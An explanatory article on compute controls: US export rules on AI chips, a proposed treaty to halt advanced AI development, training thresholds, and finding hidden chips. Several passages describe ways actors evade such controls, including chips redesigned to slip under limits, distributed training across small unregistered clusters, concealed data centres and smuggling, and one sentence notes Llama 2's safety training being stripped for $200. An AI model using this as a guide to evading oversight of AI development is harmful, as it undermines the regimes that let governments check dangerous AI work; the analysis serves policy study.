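# What compute controls should cover: installed chips, future chip production, algorithms and data

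## What is a compute control, and what could it cover?

A compute control is a rule that limits who may build or run large AI systems by limiting access to the computing hardware they need. The best-known controls are those of the United States, which since October 2022 has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It added a type of memory in December 2024, and in November 2026 it extended the rules to chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models; Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference. Chips are only one input to an AI system, so the designer of a control also has to decide which others to cover.

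The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Producing the weights takes data, algorithms and compute. Data supplies the examples, such as text, images or protein sequences. Algorithms fix the structure of the model and the procedure for adjusting its weights after each batch of examples. Compute, short for computing power, carries out the adjustments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth input, human talent, on which the other three depend.

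These inputs can partly substitute for one another. As developers raise compute, data and model size together, a model's prediction error tends to fall along a smooth curve. A better algorithm shifts the curve, so that reaching the same error takes less compute. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, using about as much data and compute as earlier work. A limit on compute therefore limits capability only while algorithms and data stay the same.

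Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished one. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, wired together to work on a single job for weeks or months. Running one copy takes far fewer, perhaps a few dozen, but popular services run many copies. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from 2021 that put inference at 80 to 90% of AI computing at Nvidia's customers and at Amazon's cloud business. The same chips can do both jobs, so counting the chips is not enough to tell which job they are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, under which the monitoring of chips would begin by distinguishing training from inference.

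### How to count compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations in a second. The compute that goes into training a model follows from four quantities:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Take 10,000 H100s. Each has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so suppose that they achieve 40% of the peak. The cluster then performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP every second. To reach 10^26 FLOP it needs 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. At the rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024, the run would cost about $390 million. (They say "no less than $100 million" for a run of this size, a floor that they worked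 out from GPT-4's training run, which was five times smaller.)

The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 Biden executive order, since revoked, that required American developers to report any training run above it. As of February 2024, no publicly known model had crossed that threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, now estimates the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. It also lists a data centre with the computing power of some 700,000 H100s, which at the same 40% utilisation could complete the 290-day job in just over four days.

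An authority can count chips and look up their peak speed, but from outside it cannot see what share of that peak they achieved or how long they worked on one job. A cap on cluster size slows training but does not limit the total compute used, because a developer with 5,000 chips instead of 10,000 can still reach 10^26 FLOP by running them for 580 days.

The same number can also be estimated from the model's parameters (its weights). *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes this method from the hardware-based estimate, which is the formula above. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives a European Commission example of each. In the hardware-based example, 370,000 hours of H100 time comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half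 of their peak. In the parameter-based example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (word fragments) comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, in line with the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. An inspector with access to both the hardware logs and the model could check one estimate against the other.

Chips differ in speed, so rules need a common measure that can be added across different chips. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it performs about half as many operations, each twice as long, so its TPP is about the same. Regulators add up the TPP of all the chips in a group. According to Morrison Foerster's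 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule on remote use applies above a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or roughly 758 H100s.

Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. Both measures rely on specifications on paper. Inference also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, so growth in inference capacity can differ widely from growth in peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that in one year, 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, while the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6. A control based on peak speed alone would have missed a good part of the increase in capacity to run agents.

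### What a control could cover

The candidates run from hardware that sits in known buildings to files that anyone can copy.

1. Installed chips, meaning all AI chips already made and delivered, wherever they are. Export rules mostly act at the moment of shipment, but The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the newest US rule can also catch a chip in a foreign data centre if its use changes.
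2. New chips, the main target of the export controls now in force.
3. The equipment and parts that make chips. The December 2024 addition, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes it, was high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds an AI chip its data.
4. Algorithms, and the research that improves them. The proposed treaty would restrict some of this research.
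5. Trained models. In January 2025 the United States put the weights of certain advanced models on its export control list. It never enforced the measure and removed it in November 2026.
6. Data. The 2023 executive order touched data indirectly, with a reporting line a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

A control on chips could cover the stock (the chips that exist at a given date) or the flow (the chips factories add each quarter). In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, enough for 1,500 clusters of the size in the example above. According to Epoch AI, the flow grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

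Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of what existed in December had been added since January. A control on new chips that began in January would have covered most of the world's AI computing power by the end of the year, but one that began in December would have missed all the existing chips, which last for several years. Regulators can't control algorithms, models and data in this way, because copying them costs almost nothing and doesn't require a factory.

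### Why compute looks easier to govern

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best of these inputs to regulate because authorities can detect it, quantify it and deny people access to it, and because only a few companies supply it. The other inputs mostly lack these properties. The ratings below are their judgements, not measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
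|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI clusters should be detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in a building that needs permits and a large power connection. An algorithm or a dataset leaves no such trace. But Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that a satellite image does not show what the computers are doing. Most data centres host ordinary work alongside AI, so a regulator depends on reports from the owner to learn which jobs are training runs.

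The inputs differ most in excludability. While one developer uses a chip, nobody else can use the same computing time, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Withdrawing a published algorithm doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Companies can keep their methods and data secret, and leading AI companies now publish much less than they did, but they decide what to withhold for their own reasons. A regulator would have to rely on that secrecy while also finding out what the companies are keeping secret.

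Compute is also easier to quantify than data or algorithms, but this advantage is narrower. Chips have published specifications and can be counted. The tokens in a dataset can be counted too, although the count doesn't measure their quality, and researchers can estimate how much compute a new algorithm saves once they have tried it. Sastry and colleagues point to the concentration of chip supply in TSMC, with about 90% of contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips in 2020, ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and Nvidia, with over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Nvidia's position is less secure in AI chips as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The bottleneck therefore looks firmer in manufacturing than in design. Nobody holds a comparable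 position in data, much of which comes from the open internet.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that better algorithms and cheaper chips steadily reduce the hardware needed for any fixed level of performance, and that developers may learn to split one training run across many smaller sites that are harder to spot. They add that some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. When a large model's weights are public, others can also undo its maker's precautions cheaply. Researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics chip. A control on large clusters does not cover these cases, so the argument for controlling compute is strongest where the danger comes from a few very large general models.

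### Two kinds of regime

An export control denies chips to particular countries and leaves the exporting country free to build as much as it likes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the US rules, stated in a January 2026 rule that its objective was maintaining "the United States' technological superiority" (BIS, 2026). The proposed treaty instead aims to stop anyone, including its own members, from creating AI far more capable than people. It would cap the total FLOP of training runs for everyone in the coalition and pressure outsiders with sanctions and visa bans. Runs below a lower threshold would need neither approval nor monitoring.

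Export controls and a universal cap would affect different hardware. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Export controls are meant to keep China's share small. A universal cap would mainly restrict American data centres, which export rules don't cover.

Export controls and universal caps also differ in how much leakage they can tolerate. An export control can still work if a few thousand chips are smuggled, because they narrow the American lead only slightly. Under a universal cap, one hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete an unapproved run of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days. As algorithms improve, a country that is ahead in chips can use the better algorithms too and so may keep its lead, but a cap meant to prevent a capability from existing at all becomes less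 effective as that capability takes less compute to reach. So even a perfect record of keeping chips out of China would be weak evidence that a universal cap could work.

### Verifiability, cost and circumvention

Whether an item belongs under a control depends on how it fares on three tests, and the answer can differ between the two regimes.

An item is verifiable if an authority can find it, count it and confirm what its holder declares. An exporting government can start from its own companies' sales records, but parties to a treaty would have to convince rivals that their declarations are true. Those rivals will want proof without having to reveal their own military or commercial secrets.

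Compute controls could do harm beyond lost sales. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of trade secrets from the regulator's files, slower economic growth, and the concentration of power in whoever decides who may use compute. They would limit these harms by excluding small-scale and non-AI computing. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a control confined to those chips need not affect most people's computers. Controls on algorithms are harder to narrow in this way, because the people who work on algorithms are also doing ordinary science.

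Circumvention means getting the forbidden capability despite the control. A buyer who cannot obtain a controlled chip can smuggle it, rent it in another country or link together a larger number of weaker ones. A developer who cannot get more chips can look for a better algorithm, though Sastry and colleagues doubt that controls add much to the already very strong incentive to do so. Given enough years, a country under export controls can also build its own supply chain, which leaves the exporter much less to withhold.

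## Which chips should count, and how many together?

A rule on AI chips needs a definition that an exporter can apply to a single product from its data sheet. The United States has one in its list of controlled goods, under the number 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the wording, which uses total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres.

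### The US definition

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any one row.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The TPP limit of 4,800 covers powerful chips of any design. The H100's TPP is 15,832, more than three times the limit. On its own, this limit would be easy to evade, because a designer could divide a large chip into several small ones for the buyer to connect. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under the limit. But it would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, and the second row would cover it. To get under the density limit, a maker has to spread the arithmetic over more silicon, which makes computing power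 more expensive.

3A090.b covers mid-range chips, and exporters can ship those designed for data centres under a quicker procedure. Neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b applies to chips with a TPP below 1,600. A chip with a tenth of an H100's TPP would fall just under that threshold, at 1,583, but a buyer would need ten of them to match one H100 and would lose time moving data between them.

BIS also limits the ways a company can understate a chip's TPP. The company must use the highest rate the maker advertises, add up all the processors on the chip and, if the chip works at several precisions, use the one that gives the largest TPP.

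The performance limits seem to remain in place after the latest changes. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule replaced a worldwide licence requirement with narrower ones and removed some exceptions, but it still identifies the chips it covers by referring to 3A090.

### How the line and the chips moved

The first version, which BIS (2022) issued in October 2022, used link speed instead of density. It covered a chip only if its arithmetic reached the equivalent of a TPP of 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Chips that train a large model together exchange results constantly, so slow links slow the training. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. It followed with the H800, which matched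 the H100 in AI arithmetic but had less than half its link speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software designed to accommodate the slower links.

In October 2023, BIS replaced the old paragraph with the present .a and .b (Federal Register, 2023). Link speed no longer mattered. The new density limit of 5.92 was just below the density of the A100, a 2020 chip, which is about 6.0. The A800 and H800 both became controlled. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip of the H100's generation with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is about 1% below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is a little below the 3.2 threshold.

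The table gives the makers' specifications, with TPP and density worked out from them.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

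The H20 was under every limit, so the US government stopped sales by telling Nvidia directly, in April 2025, that the chip needed a licence. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the government let sales resume three months later. Chinese regulators then barred their own companies from buying the chip.

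Nvidia designed the H20 to fit a particular limit, but the H200 is far above the limits, so the government had to relax its licensing policy to allow its sale to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow these sales in exchange for a 25% fee. The following month BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. JD Supra describes this range as covering chips up to the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS appears to have set the TPP ceiling to include that chip.

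In July 2026 the official in charge of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries under China's own import licences came in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* puts Nvidia's sales of licensed chips of the H100 and H200 generation to Chinese customers at $2.4 billion in the quarter to late October. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explanation, while about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Those 600,000 chips together have nearly as much computing power as the 700,000-H100 data centre on Epoch AI's list.

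### What a limit on arithmetic misses

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. The slower arithmetic is a severe limitation for training but can matter much less for inference, because a language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read through the model's weights for each token.

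A model with 40 billion weights of one byte each takes up 40 gigabytes. An H20 can read all the weights 100 times a second and an H100 about 84 times, so the H20 is faster for a single user, despite being weaker at arithmetic. When a chip serves many users together, each reading of the weights produces a token for every user, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. On peak specifications, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. This estimate leaves out the memory that each conversation needs, which would keep the H20 ahead at higher numbers of users, and the work of reading long prompts, which would favour the H100. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200. That is about right for arithmetic, but the H200 has only 20% more memory bandwidth.

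The US definition does limit memory. 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, but not once the maker has packaged it with a processor. A Chinese company that could not import the memory stacks could therefore still have bought the same kind of memory inside an H20. The January 2026 policy closes part of this gap by adding a bandwidth ceiling, but only for chips that already need a licence. A new chip with a TPP of 2,300 and twice the H20's bandwidth would still be outside 3A090, and the government would again have to stop it by letter.

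Price is also missing from the definition. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the B30A, a chip that Nvidia was reportedly planning for China, with half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price. A buyer could match a B300 cluster by installing twice as many B30As, which IFP estimated would cost a Chinese laboratory only about 20% more. The present rule does catch the B30A, because its TPP is almost double the H100's and too high for case-by-case review. But a buyer could do the same with any weaker chip that is cheap enough for its speed. A limit on each chip then raises the buyer's costs but doesn't cap the total computing power it can build, unless the government also limits the number of chips. The H200 policy limits the number by capping shipments to China at 50% of those to American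 customers. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that this would still allow nearly a million H200s.

### Borderline chips

Every server has a general-purpose processor, or CPU, and designers have begun adding circuits for AI arithmetic to CPUs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, checked more than 900 products against 3A090. It found that Tesla's D1 chip and three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs might need a full licence for China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon CPUs might need an expedited one. CSET thinks BIS probably never meant to cover CPUs, since the agency's list of examples doesn't include them.

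Including CPUs in the controls would reduce American companies' sales. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, although that figure covers all its products. CSET expects that designers would respond by disabling the AI circuits in the versions they sell to China, and that some Chinese buyers would switch to domestic CPUs for fear of losing their supply. Exempting CPUs would give China more capacity for inference, which would free its scarcer AI chips for training. Alibaba's cloud business already advertises Intel's Xeon CPUs for running AI models. The gap left by an exemption is small while few CPUs reach the limits, but CSET expects that share to grow.

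CPUs would be a harder problem for a treaty that counted all hardware, because inspectors would have to visit many data centres that have nothing to do with AI. A Xeon that falls under 3A090.b has a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, so between 53 and 158 of them add up to 16 H100-equivalents, which is a few racks of ordinary servers.

The US rule exempts consumer graphics cards and other chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, which has a TPP of about 4,700. Between three and four of these cards match one H100 in arithmetic. Each has 24 gigabytes of memory, against the H100's 80, and much slower links, so they can run small models well but are poorly suited to training large ones.

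Removing the exemption would require licences for a mass-market product to close a fairly narrow gap. Under a universal cap, counting these cards would have odd results. The proposed treaty counts chips together whenever they are in the same place, so an internet café with 54 such gaming computers would need to register as an AI site.

Among older chips, the A100 is still covered, but its predecessor, the V100 from 2017, is exempt because it has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5. Eight V100s match one H100 in arithmetic but draw more than three times as much power, so an owner who pays for electricity has good reason to retire them. Exempting them therefore does little to weaken an export control. The case for counting them is stronger under a universal cap, since a hidden project might accept the electricity bill, but the authorities would then have to find old machines in university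 departments and second-hand shops.

### How large a group should escape monitoring?

Both kinds of regime also need a limit on how many chips can be held together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university laboratory or a small company could afford but nearly all individuals could not.

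At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP every second. The treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24.

| Size of run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones, could roughly halve these times. The limit on group size helps enforce the prohibition much more than it helps with monitoring. A single unregistered group would need years to complete a prohibited run, and its hardware would be out of date by then. But it could complete a run that required approval in less than three weeks, so the authorities would need another way to find out about it.

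The limit does little to restrict inference. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), so sixteen unmonitored H100s can run them. The treaty permits this because it treats today's models as acceptable. If someone released a catastrophically dangerous model, the limit would have to fall below the small number of chips needed to run it, and Barnett doubts that governments could enforce that.

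The US rule on remote use sets its threshold about 47 times higher, at a combined TPP of 12,000,000. A group of chips that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in 38 days but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. This threshold is reasonable for a control meant to preserve a lead, and it leaves smaller customers alone. The rule counts digitally linked data centres together, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, so a provider cannot avoid it just by splitting the chips between two buildings.

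### Joining small groups over slow links

The same problem of division arises for the limit of 16. In ordinary training the chips compare results after every batch of examples, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are averaged. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call a run "distributed" if it spans several clusters and "decentralised" if it relies on contributions from a community of volunteers. They say in their slides that the newer methods reduce traffic between chips by a factor of a thousand or more. These methods are less efficient, because the copies drift apart between averages, and the loss grows with the number of groups.

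The treaty's drafters, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), anticipated that a developer might split a training run among small groups of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes their definition, which treats chips as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over any network. Splitting a run would therefore break the agreement, but the violation would be hard to prove, since the owner of any one group could say that it was working alone.

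Distributed training is so far well behind the frontier. The largest published run is Covenant-72B, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The model has about 73 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is half the level the treaty prohibits, about a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4 and roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. It matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

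Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much further the methods could go. He concludes that groups below the treaty's limit could together exceed 10^24 FLOP, and that costs climb steeply toward the scale of today's largest models. The evidence is better for the lower end of that range, because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and 16 billion parameters, then extended them to as many as 250 times more copies. He considers the finding that groups could cross the threshold robust, but the exact figures beyond 10^26 very uncertain. Covenant-72B is already within a factor of about two of the treaty's prohibited level, so the finding about the threshold doesn't require much extrapolation.

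MIRI proposes adding a memory limit, which would require registration of any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, even if its arithmetic was under the limit. The change matters most for older chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed. About 50 A100s fit under the arithmetic limit, and in the larger-memory version they hold 4,000 gigabytes in total. Only 16 of that version fit under the memory limit. With less memory at each site, a distributed run has to use a smaller model or divide the model between sites, and dividing it brings back some of the traffic that the new methods remove.

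MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. A government that wanted such a model badly enough could pay double, so MIRI's claim that this closes the loophole seems too strong. The number of sites is probably the better deterrent, since each needs equipment and visits from technicians, any of whom might report it.

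Rahman doubts two other replies. Capping internet speeds would hurt the public long before it stopped a determined developer, and monitoring internet traffic is likely to fail because distributed training needs so little of it. Lowering the limit below 16 would make evasion harder, but Barnett warns that it would also make tracking chips more difficult and intrusive. Tang and Tran describe the same dilemma for rented chips. Some of the experts they consulted thought the threshold might have to be ten times lower if a customer could split a job among ten clusters. Cloud companies would then have to log and compare the activity of many more lawful users, including academics and start-ups. Other experts thought a well-chosen threshold could still avoid affecting routine work.

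Rahman has more confidence in chip registers combined with inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. A distributed run wastes part of its computing power, so it needs more chips than a single cluster would and is harder to supply with unregistered ones. The number of unregistered chips depends on how many of the chips already in use the authorities can find.

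## Must chips that are already installed be covered, and can they be found?

A control that covered only new chips would be the simplest to run, because new chips come from a few plants, while installed chips sit in thousands of buildings and have many owners. Barnett, who wants governments to track both, expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Whether a control can leave out installed chips depends on how soon they stop mattering, which differs between an export control and a universal cap.

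### The case for covering only new chips

The main argument for not covering installed chips is that the world's AI computing power is growing quickly. Feedbagel's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, today's chips would supply 30% of the total after one year, 9% after two and less than 3% after three, even if none of them broke.

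*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the life cycle of an AI chip at "only a few years". It therefore treats sales of chips more leniently than sales of chip-making machines, which can keep producing chips for much longer. The halt it proposes might last for decades, so by its estimate today's chips would be gone for most of that time.

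The drafters give no data for this estimate, and it may reflect how long companies keep chips in service more than how long the chips can work. The cost of electricity alone would not force companies to retire an H100 early. The chip draws 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips alone. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for each H100 costs about $1,200 a year. At the 2024 rental price of $5.60 an hour, it could earn up to $49,000 a year, so the rental price could fall by 95% and still cover the electricity.

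A company is more likely to retire an H100 to free its floor space and power connection for a faster chip than because the H100 has failed. The company may then sell the working chip to a buyer unknown to the authorities. Fast replacement could therefore make installed chips harder to track by moving them from a few large companies to many small ones. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by counting broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

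Hidden chips could remain useful for years even if they failed often. If someone hid 200,000 H100s and a fifth of those still working failed each year, about 82,000 would still work after four years. At 40% of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in five weeks.

Exempting chips that are already installed would also avoid an intrusive search. Under the proposed treaty, authorities would look for small clusters by going through sales records, interviewing air-conditioning technicians and posing as buyers or sellers of chips. A control on new chips would focus on factories and deliveries instead.

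### Why the number matters more than the share

The drafters answer the growth argument by saying that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden cluster can complete a forbidden run just as quickly even if everyone else has a hundred times as many chips.

The share of computing power held outside the largest companies can fall even as the amount rises. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Chips became easier to keep track of when judged by share, but at the 3.3-fold annual growth rate, the total grew about eightfold over the same period. The amount outside those five companies therefore rose from roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents to nearly 6 million.

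This answer is convincing for a universal cap but much less so for an export control, which can tolerate some leakage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Another Epoch AI estimate puts China's share at about 10%. As the American stock of chips grows, the chips already in China matter less, and an exporting government loses little by concentrating on new sales.

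### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Epoch AI's January 2026 count of more than 15 million H100-equivalents is out of date. *Largest AI Data Center*, a later analysis of Epoch AI's data, gives 20.2 million for 31 March. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply about the same total for the end of 2025, so 20.2 million may be a better estimate for the start of 2026 than for the end of March.

The stock has certainly grown since. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments that add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. The stock would have reached about 34 million by the end of September 2026 if shipments continued at that rate, or nearly 50 million if the stock grew 3.3-fold a year.

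Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the 20.2 million figure in *How to Catch a GPU* to ask how many chips could be hidden. They treat it as a count of chips, but it matches Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is lower because each of the newest chips counts as more than one H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data cites Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation by October 2025.

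Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents (78%) to the companies that own them and assigned another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. If the traced share is still 78%, between 7.5 and 11 million H100-equivalents now have no named corporate owner.

Epoch AI estimated who owns Nvidia's chips and did not track them by serial number. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership data, researchers divided Nvidia's sales among customers using analysts' estimates of each customer's share, then compared the results with what those companies spent on equipment. An error of one percentage point in the world total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The method can show who owns most of the chips, but it could not detect that 1% of them had gone missing.

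A gap of that size is realistic. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China. Its world total is based on chipmakers' sales, so those chips are probably among the ones with no named owner. It cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. The treaty's drafters estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled so far.

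If 1% of the 20.2 million were missing and each unit were an H100, about 200,000 chips would be outside the regime. Together, at 40% of peak speed, they could complete 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. At a single site they would draw about 200 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. An owner could instead spread them over twenty sites of 10,000 chips each. Each site could complete the same computation alone in 290 days, or the sites could share the work over slow links and lose some efficiency.

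Under the treaty's much lower limit of 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in 29 days. That is about one in every 20,000 chips in the March total. No estimate based on sales and spending could be nearly that accurate, so a treaty with this limit would require searching for the chips themselves.

### Finding chips is one of three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of a universal limit into three tasks. Inspectors have to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that their owners have not declared.

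Inspectors should be able to monitor chips whose location they know, even if the limit on computing power falls. If monitoring leaves doubts, inspectors can have the chips' power cut off. If new chips are going missing, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Finding undeclared chips gets steadily harder as the limit falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and inspectors have many more buildings to check.

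Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Two contain no measure for finding hidden chips, and only the treaty drafted at MIRI would gather chips into monitored sites. Most of the detail in the others is about checking chips already declared.

If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, the authorities would need to search for untracked chips only once, when an agreement came into force. The intrusive part of the regime would then be temporary, which weakens one objection to covering installed chips. In practice, thieves might steal chips in transit and owners might remove them from monitored sites, so the authorities would probably need to keep some capacity to search.

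### What a search can see

The table lists Koopmanschap and Barten's findings and how long a site of each size would take to complete a forbidden run if its H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Hard to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours | 29 days |
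| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Could escape detection | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other buildings | Likely to escape a physical search | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign | 290 days | 79 years |

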